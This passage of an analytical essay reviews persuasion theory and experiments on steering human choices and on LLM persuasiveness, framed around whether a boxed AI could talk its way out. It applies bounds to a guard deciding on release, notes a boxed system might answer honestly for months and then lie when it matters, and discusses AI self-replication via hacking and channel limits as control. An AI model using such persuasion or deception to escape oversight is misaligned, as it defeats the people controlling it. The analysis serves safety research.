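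Barak and Edelman's argument also does not rule out simple long plans made up of short-term tasks. They expect AI to be excellent at such tasks, including hacking. A system with no special talent for strategy could break into many computers and use them to run more copies of itself. People would use AI to try to stop it, and Barak and Edelman suggest that short-term AI could make their software much more secure. The outcome would then depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and the limits of ten-year forecasts do not settle that question.

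Planning also requires predicting what will happen *if* someone takes a certain action, a skill that forecasting contests barely test. Evidence that helps predict an event may not show how an action would affect it. Firms that hire insolvency lawyers go bankrupt more often than other firms, but the lawyers are not the cause. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI equals or beats top humans on standard questions, but that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought it was still worse than superforecasters at conditional ones. The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they cannot do with a real country.

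### The Riemann hypothesis and political plans

Forecasters have been bad at predicting the progress of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

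Noahpinion reports that earlier in the year an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle for 87 years. These results show that mathematics had a lot of room to improve on what humans had done. They also count against the broadest version of Chollet's claim, since generations of mathematicians had notebooks, colleagues and, more recently, computers, and still fell well short of what was possible. Chollet could reply that the machines succeeded through speed and memory, with hardly any advantage in intelligence. That might preserve the definition, but it wouldn't reassure anyone worried about what the machines can do.

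Mathematics suits long chains of reasoning much better than politics does. If each of the 17 million lines had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong and nothing caught the errors, the chance that the whole proof was right would be less than 1 in 10^70. The checker prevents this by rejecting bad steps as they appear. A line that passes stays correct, and studying the prime numbers does not change them. The system can also discard a million failed attempts and lose only computing time.

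A party leader planning the next decade has no such checker. A promise that wins votes this year may lose them in four years, after opponents have responded and the economy has changed, and the same election never takes place twice. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because mistakes on a real road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, such as trials of economic policy. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, makes the related point that better reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones.

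Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence of how well any mind could plan a political campaign. Some steps in a campaign do resemble mathematics. A loophole in an election law, an error in a rival's published accounts or a flaw in the software that stores the party's membership list is hard to find but fairly easy to verify. A system could be far better than people at finding these and no better at predicting how voters will react to them.

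## One-bit signals: a prosecutor's report and a rigged reward game

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far a self-interested sender could sway a listener who reasons perfectly, knows what the sender wants and allows for it. Voters are hard to predict, but economists can work out exactly how this imaginary listener would respond to any message.

In the example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the judge convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the outcome fully and honestly. The judge knows how the investigation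 works and why the prosecutor chose it.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the guilty 30 per cent. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it has two possible results, positive and negative. Every guilty defendant gets a positive result, but so do three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get positive results. The judge knows these figures, concludes that a positive result means a 50 per cent chance of guilt, and convicts those 60 defendants while acquitting the other 40. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 per cent are innocent.

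The judge gains nothing from the report. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100, and following the report is also right in 70, because it means convicting all 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 of the 70 innocent ones. Mercier argued that people stop listening to senders who don't benefit them on average, but this judge has no reason to stop, because listening does no harm either.

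### Prior divided by threshold

The prosecutor can't get a conviction rate above 60 per cent, whatever the investigation. If the judge reasons correctly, the judge's estimates of the chance of guilt must average 30 per cent across all defendants, so evidence that makes some look guiltier must make others look less guilty.

Let *p* be the prior, meaning the chance of guilt before any evidence, and let *t* be the threshold at which the judge convicts. If the judge convicts a share *q* of defendants, each of them has a chance of guilt of at least *t*, so together they contribute at least *q* × *t* to the average. The others can't contribute less than zero. So *p* is at least *q* × *t*, and therefore

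*q* ≤ *p* / *t*.

With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 0.6. A more cautious judge lowers it:

| Chance of guilt the judge requires | Highest possible conviction rate | Innocent people convicted, per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30 |
| 75% | 40% | 10 |
| 90% | 33.3% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 30.3% | 0.3 |

If the judge must be 90 per cent sure to convict, the prosecutor can win only a third of cases, barely more than by telling the plain truth. The same formula applies to a guard who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a boxed AI is safe and must be 98 per cent sure before releasing it. If the guard reasons as well as the judge, no evidence the AI arranges could lead to its release in more than about 2 per cent of such cases.

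One bit is enough to reach the limit. Suppose a prosecutor replaces many different messages that all lead to conviction with the single word "convict". The judge's belief on receiving that word is an average of beliefs that were all at or above the threshold, so the judge still convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the general rule that a sender never needs more messages than the receiver has possible actions. A judge choosing among eight sentences might need three bits, but one bit is always enough for a judge who can only convict or acquit. A prosecutor therefore can't win more convictions with a thousand-page report than with a single word. A superintelligence can't win more than a person who can do the arithmetic, provided that both can find out who is guilty.

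The report gives the judge an average of only 0.28 bits of information about the defendant's guilt. With a prior probability of guilt of 0.3, the judge starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. A positive result, which comes up 60 per cent of the time, leaves 1 bit, and a negative result leaves none, so the average left over is 0.6 bits. A fully truthful investigation would convey all 0.88 bits and produce half as many convictions.

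The prosecutor gains because the judge's response jumps when the chance of guilt reaches 50 per cent. If the judge instead fined each defendant in proportion to the chance of guilt, the average fine would be 30 per cent of the maximum under any investigation, because the judge's average belief is always 30 per cent. A prosecutor who cared only about the average fine could not change it by choosing a different investigation.

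### Half a message per decision

A sender can influence many decisions with less than one bit per decision. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, give the example of a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. A good project earns the investors 1 unit and a bad one loses them 7, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure that it is good. With one yes-or-no message per project, the firm can get 57 per cent of its projects approved (0.5 ÷ 0.875).

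Now suppose the investors allow only one message for every two projects. If the firm reports on half of its projects and ignores the rest, it gets 29 per cent approved. It can get 33 per cent approved by sending one message about each pair, saying "yes" whenever both projects are good and one time in six when only one is. The firm then says "yes" a third of the time. After a "yes", each project in the pair has a 7/8 chance of being good, so the investors approve both. If there are a great many projects and every message depends on all of them, the firm can get close to 51.9 per cent approved.

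Halving the channel therefore lowers the firm's result by about five percentage points. The loss is small because the best scheme with unlimited messages conveys only 0.69 bits about each project. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor who plans the messages for a thousand cases together could come close to 600 convictions with only about 280 yes-or-no messages.

### When the sender can say anything

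The prosecutor depends on the law that compels an honest report. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to similar constraints, such as the rule that major journals will consider a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients. They also show that letting the prosecutor hide results wouldn't change the outcome, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the prosecutor discloses.

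Without any such constraint, the prosecutor can simply assert that a defendant is guilty. Economists call this cheap talk, because the message costs nothing and the facts do not restrict what the sender may say. If the word "guilty" made conviction more likely, the prosecutor would use it in every case. The judge knows this and ignores the word, so the chance of guilt stays at 30 per cent and everyone goes free. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a course at MIT, gives the general result: a sender who always wants the same one of two actions can convey nothing by cheap talk. A longer speech would not help, and neither would a cleverer speaker. (A factor of a public key escapes this problem because the receiver can check it.)

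A sender whose aims partly match the receiver's can convey some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that such a sender, who knows some quantity, will reveal at most which of several ranges it falls in, and that closer aims allow more informative messages.

Suppose an engineer knows how much maintenance a bridge needs, which could equally well be anything from nothing to £100 million. The manager wants to spend exactly that amount, while the engineer always wants £5 million more. The manager can't take exact figures at face value, because the engineer would inflate them. But three vague messages can work:

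| Message | What the bridge needs | What the manager spends |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | £0 to £13.3 million | £6.7 million |
| "Some" | £13.3 to £46.7 million | £30 million |
| "A lot" | £46.7 to £100 million | £73.3 million |

If the bridge needs exactly £13.3 million, the engineer would like £18.3 million, which is as far from £6.7 million as from £30 million. An engineer whose bridge needs less than £13.3 million prefers the honest "a little", because exaggerating would bring in far too much money. For this to work at every boundary, each range must be £20 million wider than the one below it, which is four times the engineer's bias. Four ranges would need more than 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = £120 million, so they don't fit. So the engineer can send at most three useful messages, or about 1.6 bits, even through an unlimited channel. If the bias were £1 million, seven messages would fit. At £25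 million or more, the manager could learn nothing.

Even a sender who cares only about making a sale can sometimes be believed. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

Being believed is harder when one sale pays more than the other. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that such a sender gains credibility by making self-serving information less reliable. Suppose a shop assistant earns £1 for selling a basic model and £2 for a deluxe one. Each customer is equally likely to need either, and buys only if at least 75 per cent sure of choosing the right one. If the assistant recommends the deluxe model to everyone who needs it and to a third of those who don't, a customer who hears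 that recommendation is exactly 75 per cent sure. If such customers buy half the time, recommending the deluxe model earns £1 on average. Recommending the basic model also earns £1, so the assistant gains nothing by pushing the deluxe one. An assistant who could commit to the same recommendations in advance, as the prosecutor does, would earn £1.67 on average, and one who said nothing would earn nothing. Wolitzky cautions that the cheap-talk result may be fragile. Because both recommendations are equally profitable, even a small private preference could lead the assistant to choose one regardless of what the customer needs.

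### What the ideal judge has to know

Kamenica (2019) notes in a review that this research is about people who understand how their information was produced and respond to it rationally. The judge has to reason correctly from evidence, know the prosecutor's aims and know how the investigation produces its results.

The limits can disappear if any of this is missing. If the judge wrongly believes that only one innocent defendant in ten gets a positive result, a positive result seems to imply an 81 per cent chance of guilt. The prosecutor can then win every case with a test that is positive for everyone, whereas the limit with a well-informed judge is 60 per cent. If the judge mistakes the prosecutor for a neutral expert, the prosecutor could win every case just by asserting guilt, which should achieve nothing.

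The sender's success also depends on what the sender knows. Robertson studied a judge who gives more weight to the harm of a wrongful conviction than to the benefit of a just verdict. The prosecutor can gain from persuasion even if this aversion is extreme, but not if the prosecutor underestimates it. An investigation designed to make the judge 50 per cent sure of guilt will not get a conviction from a judge who requires 55. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) instead drops the assumption that the prosecutor knows how common guilt is.

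A more capable sender could therefore gain an advantage by understanding the receiver better. A prosecutor who knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 50 and 75 per cent can design the investigation for 75 and be sure of a 40 per cent conviction rate. A prosecutor who knows that the threshold is 50 per cent can get a 60 per cent rate. Even perfect knowledge of the judge can't add more than those 20 percentage points.

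### Steering players with smiley faces

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program that learns how people make choices and uses that to steer them. They tested it on players who didn't know anyone was trying to influence them.

One of their games was introduced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) for a competition between methods of influencing choices. A player chooses between two squares 100 times, and after each choice sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the program sets whether each square would pay. It is meant to get the player to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it controls only their timing.

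Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a small neural network, the learner model, on the records of 484 people who had played against ordinary reward schedules. It predicted a player's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against the learner model, because training it on people would have taken far too long. Then 157 new players faced the adversary online. During each game, the learner model tracked the player's choices, and the adversary used this record to place the next rewards.

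The players chose the target 70 per cent of the time, though with equal rewards one might expect 50. Simulated games show how the adversary did it. It began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the player had settled on that square, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player never saw them. Meanwhile it rewarded the target only now and then, which was enough to keep the player there and saved rewards for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often again.

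Unlike the judge, the players could not know how the program produced their evidence. Each face truthfully showed whether the chosen square had given a reward, but the program placed one square's rewards where players would miss them. A judge's beliefs average out to the truth over many cases, whereas the players' experience was misleading on average because it made that square look worse than the other when both had equal rewards.

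Two other games gave the adversary different means of influence. In one, players saw 350 signals in a row and had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90 per cent, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could only choose the order of the signals, and it did so without observing the player. It put more of the rare signals towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players didn't become alert. The 139 players who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

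The third game had ten rounds. In each, the player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the program. The game tripled the investment, and the program returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the result. An adversary trained to make as much as possible earned significantly more from its 209 players than a program that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. A boxed system could similarly give accurate answers for months and then a false one when it mattered most. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap.

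### How many bits the steering took

Dan and Loewenstein calculate that about 6 × 10^46 reward schedules satisfy the rule of 25 rewards per square. Choosing one of them takes about 155 bits, or 1.6 bits per trial. The player sees much less of this, because each trial shows only one face. If about a quarter of the faces smile, they carry at most 0.8 bits each, or some 80 bits per game. The same kind of count gives upper limits for the other two games:

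| Game | What the adversary chose | Bits per game, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | When each square paid | 155 chosen, about 80 seen | Target choices 70%, against an expected 50% |
| Common and rare signals | The order of 350 signals | 160 | 11.7 errors, up from 9.5 |
| Investment | One of five repayments, ten times | 23 | Higher earnings than random repayment |

In the first game, players chose the target about one extra time for every four bits they saw. In the signal game, it took about 70 bits to cause one extra error. The prosecutor's single bit raised the chance of conviction by 60 percentage points, but the judge was ready to act on the report, while the players had only small clues about which square to prefer.

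How much the adversary achieved depended heavily on having the right model of the player. Both research teams also tried their methods on simulated players that use Q-learning, a standard formula in which a learner keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and mostly picks the better one. An adversary designed for a different kind of player lost most of its effect:

| Simulated player | Target choices, adversary designed for this player | Target choices, adversary designed for another kind |
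|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Dan and Loewenstein) | 70% | 52% |
| Q-learning (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 73.4% | 55.2% |
| Model trained on people (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 76.4% | 58.1% |

The figure fell from 76.4 per cent in simulation to 70 per cent with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those who supplied the training data. The model was also tiny, with only ten units in its recurrent layer, according to the paper's supplement. A larger model trained on more people might steer players better, but we can't tell from these experiments how much better.

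### A rule written by hand

Dan and Loewenstein's competition later tested the same game on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning entry in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It used no trained model of the player and relied instead on their hunch that people are drawn to regular patterns even when the patterns bring no extra profit.

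Their rule at first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so a player who stayed with that square could keep finding new patterns. If the player tried the other square, the pattern paused until they came back. The other square's rewards came when the player seemed committed to the target, or were grouped at the end of the game. The 262 people who played under this rule chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time.

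This confirms that well-timed rewards can shift choices by about 20 percentage points in this game. It also means the neural network did no better than three scientists with a good idea, although nobody tested the two methods side by side. Seventy per cent may be close to the most that 50 evenly divided rewards can achieve, or both methods may have been far from the best possible. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because they made several design choices arbitrarily and think other patterns might attract people even more.

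Observing the player helped only moderately. The handwritten rule did about five points better than the best schedule fixed in advance, so a sender that couldn't observe the player could still produce roughly three quarters of the shift.

The players had little reason to resist. They received 40 cents for taking part and one cent per reward. Under the handwritten rule, players who divided their choices fairly evenly between the squares won 28 rewards on average and the rest won 24.6, so favoring one square cost about 3.4 cents. A player who knew that each square held exactly 25 rewards could have chosen the neglected square near the end and collected many of the rewards the program had delayed. Neither experiment tested players who had been warned, or choices that mattered to them.

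The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. The handwritten rule had a large standardised effect of 1.16. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies of nudges, which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented. That analysis found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Part of the difference may be that players' only evidence about the two squares came from the program, while shoppers and patients can usually get evidence elsewhere.

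## Written messages and conversations: AI systems against expert persuaders

Each face in the reward game carried less than one bit. A 200-word message drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand words can carry up to 2,000 bits, enough for an argument and its evidence. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger AI models write more persuasive messages than smaller ones.

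Twenty-four language models wrote 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. Each of 25,982 adults read one of these messages, one by a human researcher, or nothing, and then rated their agreement with the policy. The effect of a message is the average agreement of the people who read it minus that of the people who read nothing, in percentage points (pp).

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A model of average size for the experiment, about 38 billion parameters, shifted agreement by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 percentage points. In direct comparisons, two of the leading commercial models of the time were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

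This is the best experimental evidence that persuasion has a low ceiling, but the ceiling depends on how the curve continues beyond the model sizes tested. A curve that rises 2.9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in model size never levels off. The team also fitted a curve that does level off, which looks much like the first over the tested sizes and matched the data slightly better. It predicts that a model a hundred times larger than the assumed size of the biggest ones would gain only 1.25 points, compared with 5.8 on the first curve.

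The larger models may have done better mainly because they completed the task. Models that often strayed off topic or wrote garbled English persuaded nobody. The leading models already scored full marks for legibility, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side, so they could not gain more by improving on these measures. But a message can meet all three criteria and still be a poor argument. The effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 between models.

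That spread suggests some room for improvement. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 32 drafts would be about 7 percentage points more persuasive than a typical one, which would more than double the average effect. Choosing one draft out of 32 takes only five bits of information, but it is hard to know which is best before anybody reads them.

Other early comparisons also found AI and people about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and in four of the seven, participants only read a fixed message.

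### What a conversation adds

A fixed message is open-loop, because the writer never learns the reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion by 2.9 percentage points more than a 200-word message from the same model, a 41 per cent larger shift. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points, or 52 per cent. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift.

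We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from feedback, because the models also wrote more in a conversation than in a single message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring made AI clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments used different issues and people, and they give the more reliable estimate for conversation because they were much larger.

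The British experiments also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, in place of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 drafts of each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
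| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size but differed in their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. Changing it improved persuasion more than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in initial training. So the flattening curve for model size describes only one way a system can improve.

Choosing among drafts gives direct evidence of how much messages differ in their effect. The team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 percentage points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models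 gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter.

Information about the person hardly made the models more persuasive. The models could use people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, politics and other details. In theory such information can help a lot, as it did for the prosecutor who knew the judge's exact threshold. Either these details were of little use for predicting what would change someone's mind, or the models couldn't use them effectively.

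The most persuasive conversations contained many claims that someone could check. The number of such claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions. Conversations with more claims also tended to contain more false ones. Telling the later GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the study, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since one model became no more persuasive when the team told it to make things up.

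Combining the best model, instructions and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The overall effect is nearly three times the average effect of the single messages, though the two experiments used different issues and countries.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with political campaign videos in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, some people watched a 30 to 60 second campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to residents of their state, while others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.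 These figures measure changes in how many people took a side, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimate of 5.9 for a video from an earlier experiment.

The chatbots wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, while a speaker in a one-minute advertisement gets through perhaps 150. The result shows that a conversation with a chatbot can do more than an advertisement, but people who would watch the advertisement may not talk to a chatbot at all. Opinions about familiar candidates also move less than opinions about policies. Scientific American reported on an experiment in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and shifted the opinions of more than 2,000 Americans by only a couple of points, though advertisements usually achieve even less.

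In the second experiment, instructing models to rely on information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Without that instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, and conversations with such appeals tended to change opinions more.

### The contest with debaters and canvassers

Out-persuading a skilled person in conversation is a different test from out-persuading an advertisement, which can't adapt to a reader's replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In 18,978 conversations, AI models and 295 human persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

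The human side had five kinds of persuader:

- ordinary people recruited online;
- the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament;
- elite debaters who had competed at world championships;
- elite debaters who had also received coaching;
- professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The experts had good reason to try hard, as the prizes included cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also received £140 an hour. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance. The canvassers had a week to prepare, and the elite debaters held about five practice conversations each.

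In the first three experiments, software matched each participant with a human or an AI persuader without revealing which. The two discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, typically for six turns and 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement before and after on three scales from 0 to 100. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI models shifted opinion by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with the control group. They outperformed the elite debaters by 4.6 points across the experiments, and by 6.0 points when the comparison included only AI conversations from the same experiment as the debaters. They outperformed the canvassers by 5.9 points. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of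 humans. No individual human did better than the AI average.

Coaching was meant to give the debaters a fairer chance. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, look at their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The AI still led by 4.1 percentage points after the coaching.

The best human persuaders in the contest did not reach the limit of how persuasive a text conversation can be. Some rules may have widened the gap between them and the AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the humans could not start typing until their partner had replied. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend or a trusted doctor might do better than either a debater or an AI.

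### Fifty-one words and ninety-two seconds

The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in less than a second. The elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Both used the same chat window, but the AI could send far more through it. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI's replies and shortened its messages in some conversations, aiming for the debaters' averages in the first experiment of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

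The delay was easy to impose, but the models were bad at writing to length, so the team changed the length instruction daily to make up for earlier errors. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words halfway through the planned conversations, its target for the second half would be 42, to bring the overall average to 51. The messages ended up averaging 55 words.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0. Dividing each effect by the number of words gives a rough idea of how well each persuader used the channel. The last two columns are arithmetic from the experiment's averages, not figures that Hackenburg and colleagues report:

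| Persuader | Words per message | Messages per conversation | Effect (pp) | Words per conversation | Effect per 100 words (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | 6.5 | 13.9 | about 1,900 | 0.7 |
| AI with limits | 55 | 6.4 | 9.7 | about 350 | 2.8 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | 9.8 | about 280 | 3.5 |

The unrestricted AI persuaded people more per conversation but much less per word. Cutting its text by more than four fifths reduced its effect by less than a third. The additional 1,550 words increased the effect by 4.2 percentage points, or less than 0.3 points per hundred words.

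The coached debaters shifted opinion slightly more per word than the restricted AI. The limits applied to each message, not to the whole conversation, and conversations with the AI had more turns, so the AI matched the debaters' overall effect by writing about a quarter more text. This small difference does not prove that the debaters were more skilful, because the average effect per word falls as a conversation gets longer. But it gives no sign that the AI had greater leverage, measured as the shift in opinion per bit sent.

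Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words persuaded people by adding more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. People rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only six or seven points lower for feeling understood and for enjoyment. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89 per cent of the variation in their persuasive effects. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team found that the remaining difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from chance.

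### Whether a better persuader would need the words

The result can support the case for confining an AI to a narrow channel. The models in the contest had far more facts available than any debater and could have chosen the best few for each person. But they lost their entire lead when they could send only a few, which suggests that they were not especially good at choosing. An operator can impose the same limits with a few lines of software, without understanding how the system works.

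Reading time also limits how much a writer can gain by adding text. Persuasion rises roughly logarithmically with the number of claims, and about tripling the claims added 4.2 percentage points. If the pattern continued, the next 4.2 points would take more than 110 claims and, at the same density, nearly 6,000 words. Most people would need about 25 minutes to read that much. A more intelligent writer can't make them read faster, and few would read for that long unless someone paid them.

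But the models in the experiment had not been trained for short messages. They provided a lot of information, a strategy that earlier studies had found effective in unrestricted conversations. Their tie with the debaters at 55 words is weak evidence about what a specialist in messages of that length could do. As in the forecasting contests, both competitors may have performed well below what is possible.

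Some evidence suggests that a model can become more persuasive without writing more. In the 2025 experiments, having a second model choose among drafts made the open models 2.3 pp more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.3 pp, so the extra claims would explain only about a seventh of the improvement. The rest presumably came from better claims or better presentation. The second model had learned from fewer than 60,000 conversations. A system that understood people much better might choose much better drafts, though nobody has measured the gain.

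Another experiment found that an AI could still persuade people when it wrote about half as much. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. In the standard version, the AI wrote 1,226 words per conversation and belief fell by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When told to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive, the AI wrote 588 words and belief fell by 13.8 points. This difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79 per cent of the effect of a whole conversation.

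This does not contradict the contest as much as it may seem to. The experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so a smaller loss like the one in the contest could have gone unnoticed. Even the brief version was longer than the restricted AI's 350 words, and it came without delays. The restricted AI made people wait for about ten minutes in total, which may have bored them, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the word limit and the delay separately. (In a smaller experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the length of a chatbot's answers and how persuasive they were, but the lengths differed for reasons that make this hard to interpret.)

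Costello and colleagues found that the AI's persuasiveness depended on facts and reasoning. When they told it to persuade people without either, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect, so a warning may not protect the person at the receiving end of a channel. This is less worrying as evidence about people's judgement, because the AI was mostly correcting false beliefs with good evidence, which ought to convince even an ideal sceptic.

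On balance, the contest shows that a limit on words and speed removes the advantage of the models that existed in early 2026, but a better persuader might still outperform humans under the same limit. A fairer test would train a model specifically to persuade in 50 words, perhaps by choosing among thousands of drafts, and match it against the same debaters.

The restricted AI still shifted opinion by 9.7 percentage points, as much as some of the world's best debaters did after coaching. Its 350 words could carry up to 3,500 bits, far more than an Oracle can send by picking an answer from a list. None of these experiments tested a persuader limited to one word or one sentence.

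### A pound for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment of the expert contest, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people would give money after being persuaded, rather than just say they agreed with a policy. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI that discussed an unrelated topic.

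The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023, so its staff knew the cause well. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6p per person and the AI by 21.3p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave.

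The canvassers were not used to text chat, since fundraisers usually talk to people in person, so AI's 15p advantage may not carry over to face-to-face fundraising. The result does show that AI's lead extends beyond changing stated opinions to persuading people to give up a small amount of real money. Earlier work gave reason to doubt this, because AI's effects on attitudes do not always match its effects on behaviour.

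When the team offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, it could no longer detect any influence from the AI or the canvassers. Among 2,782 people who gave their opinions on policy again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

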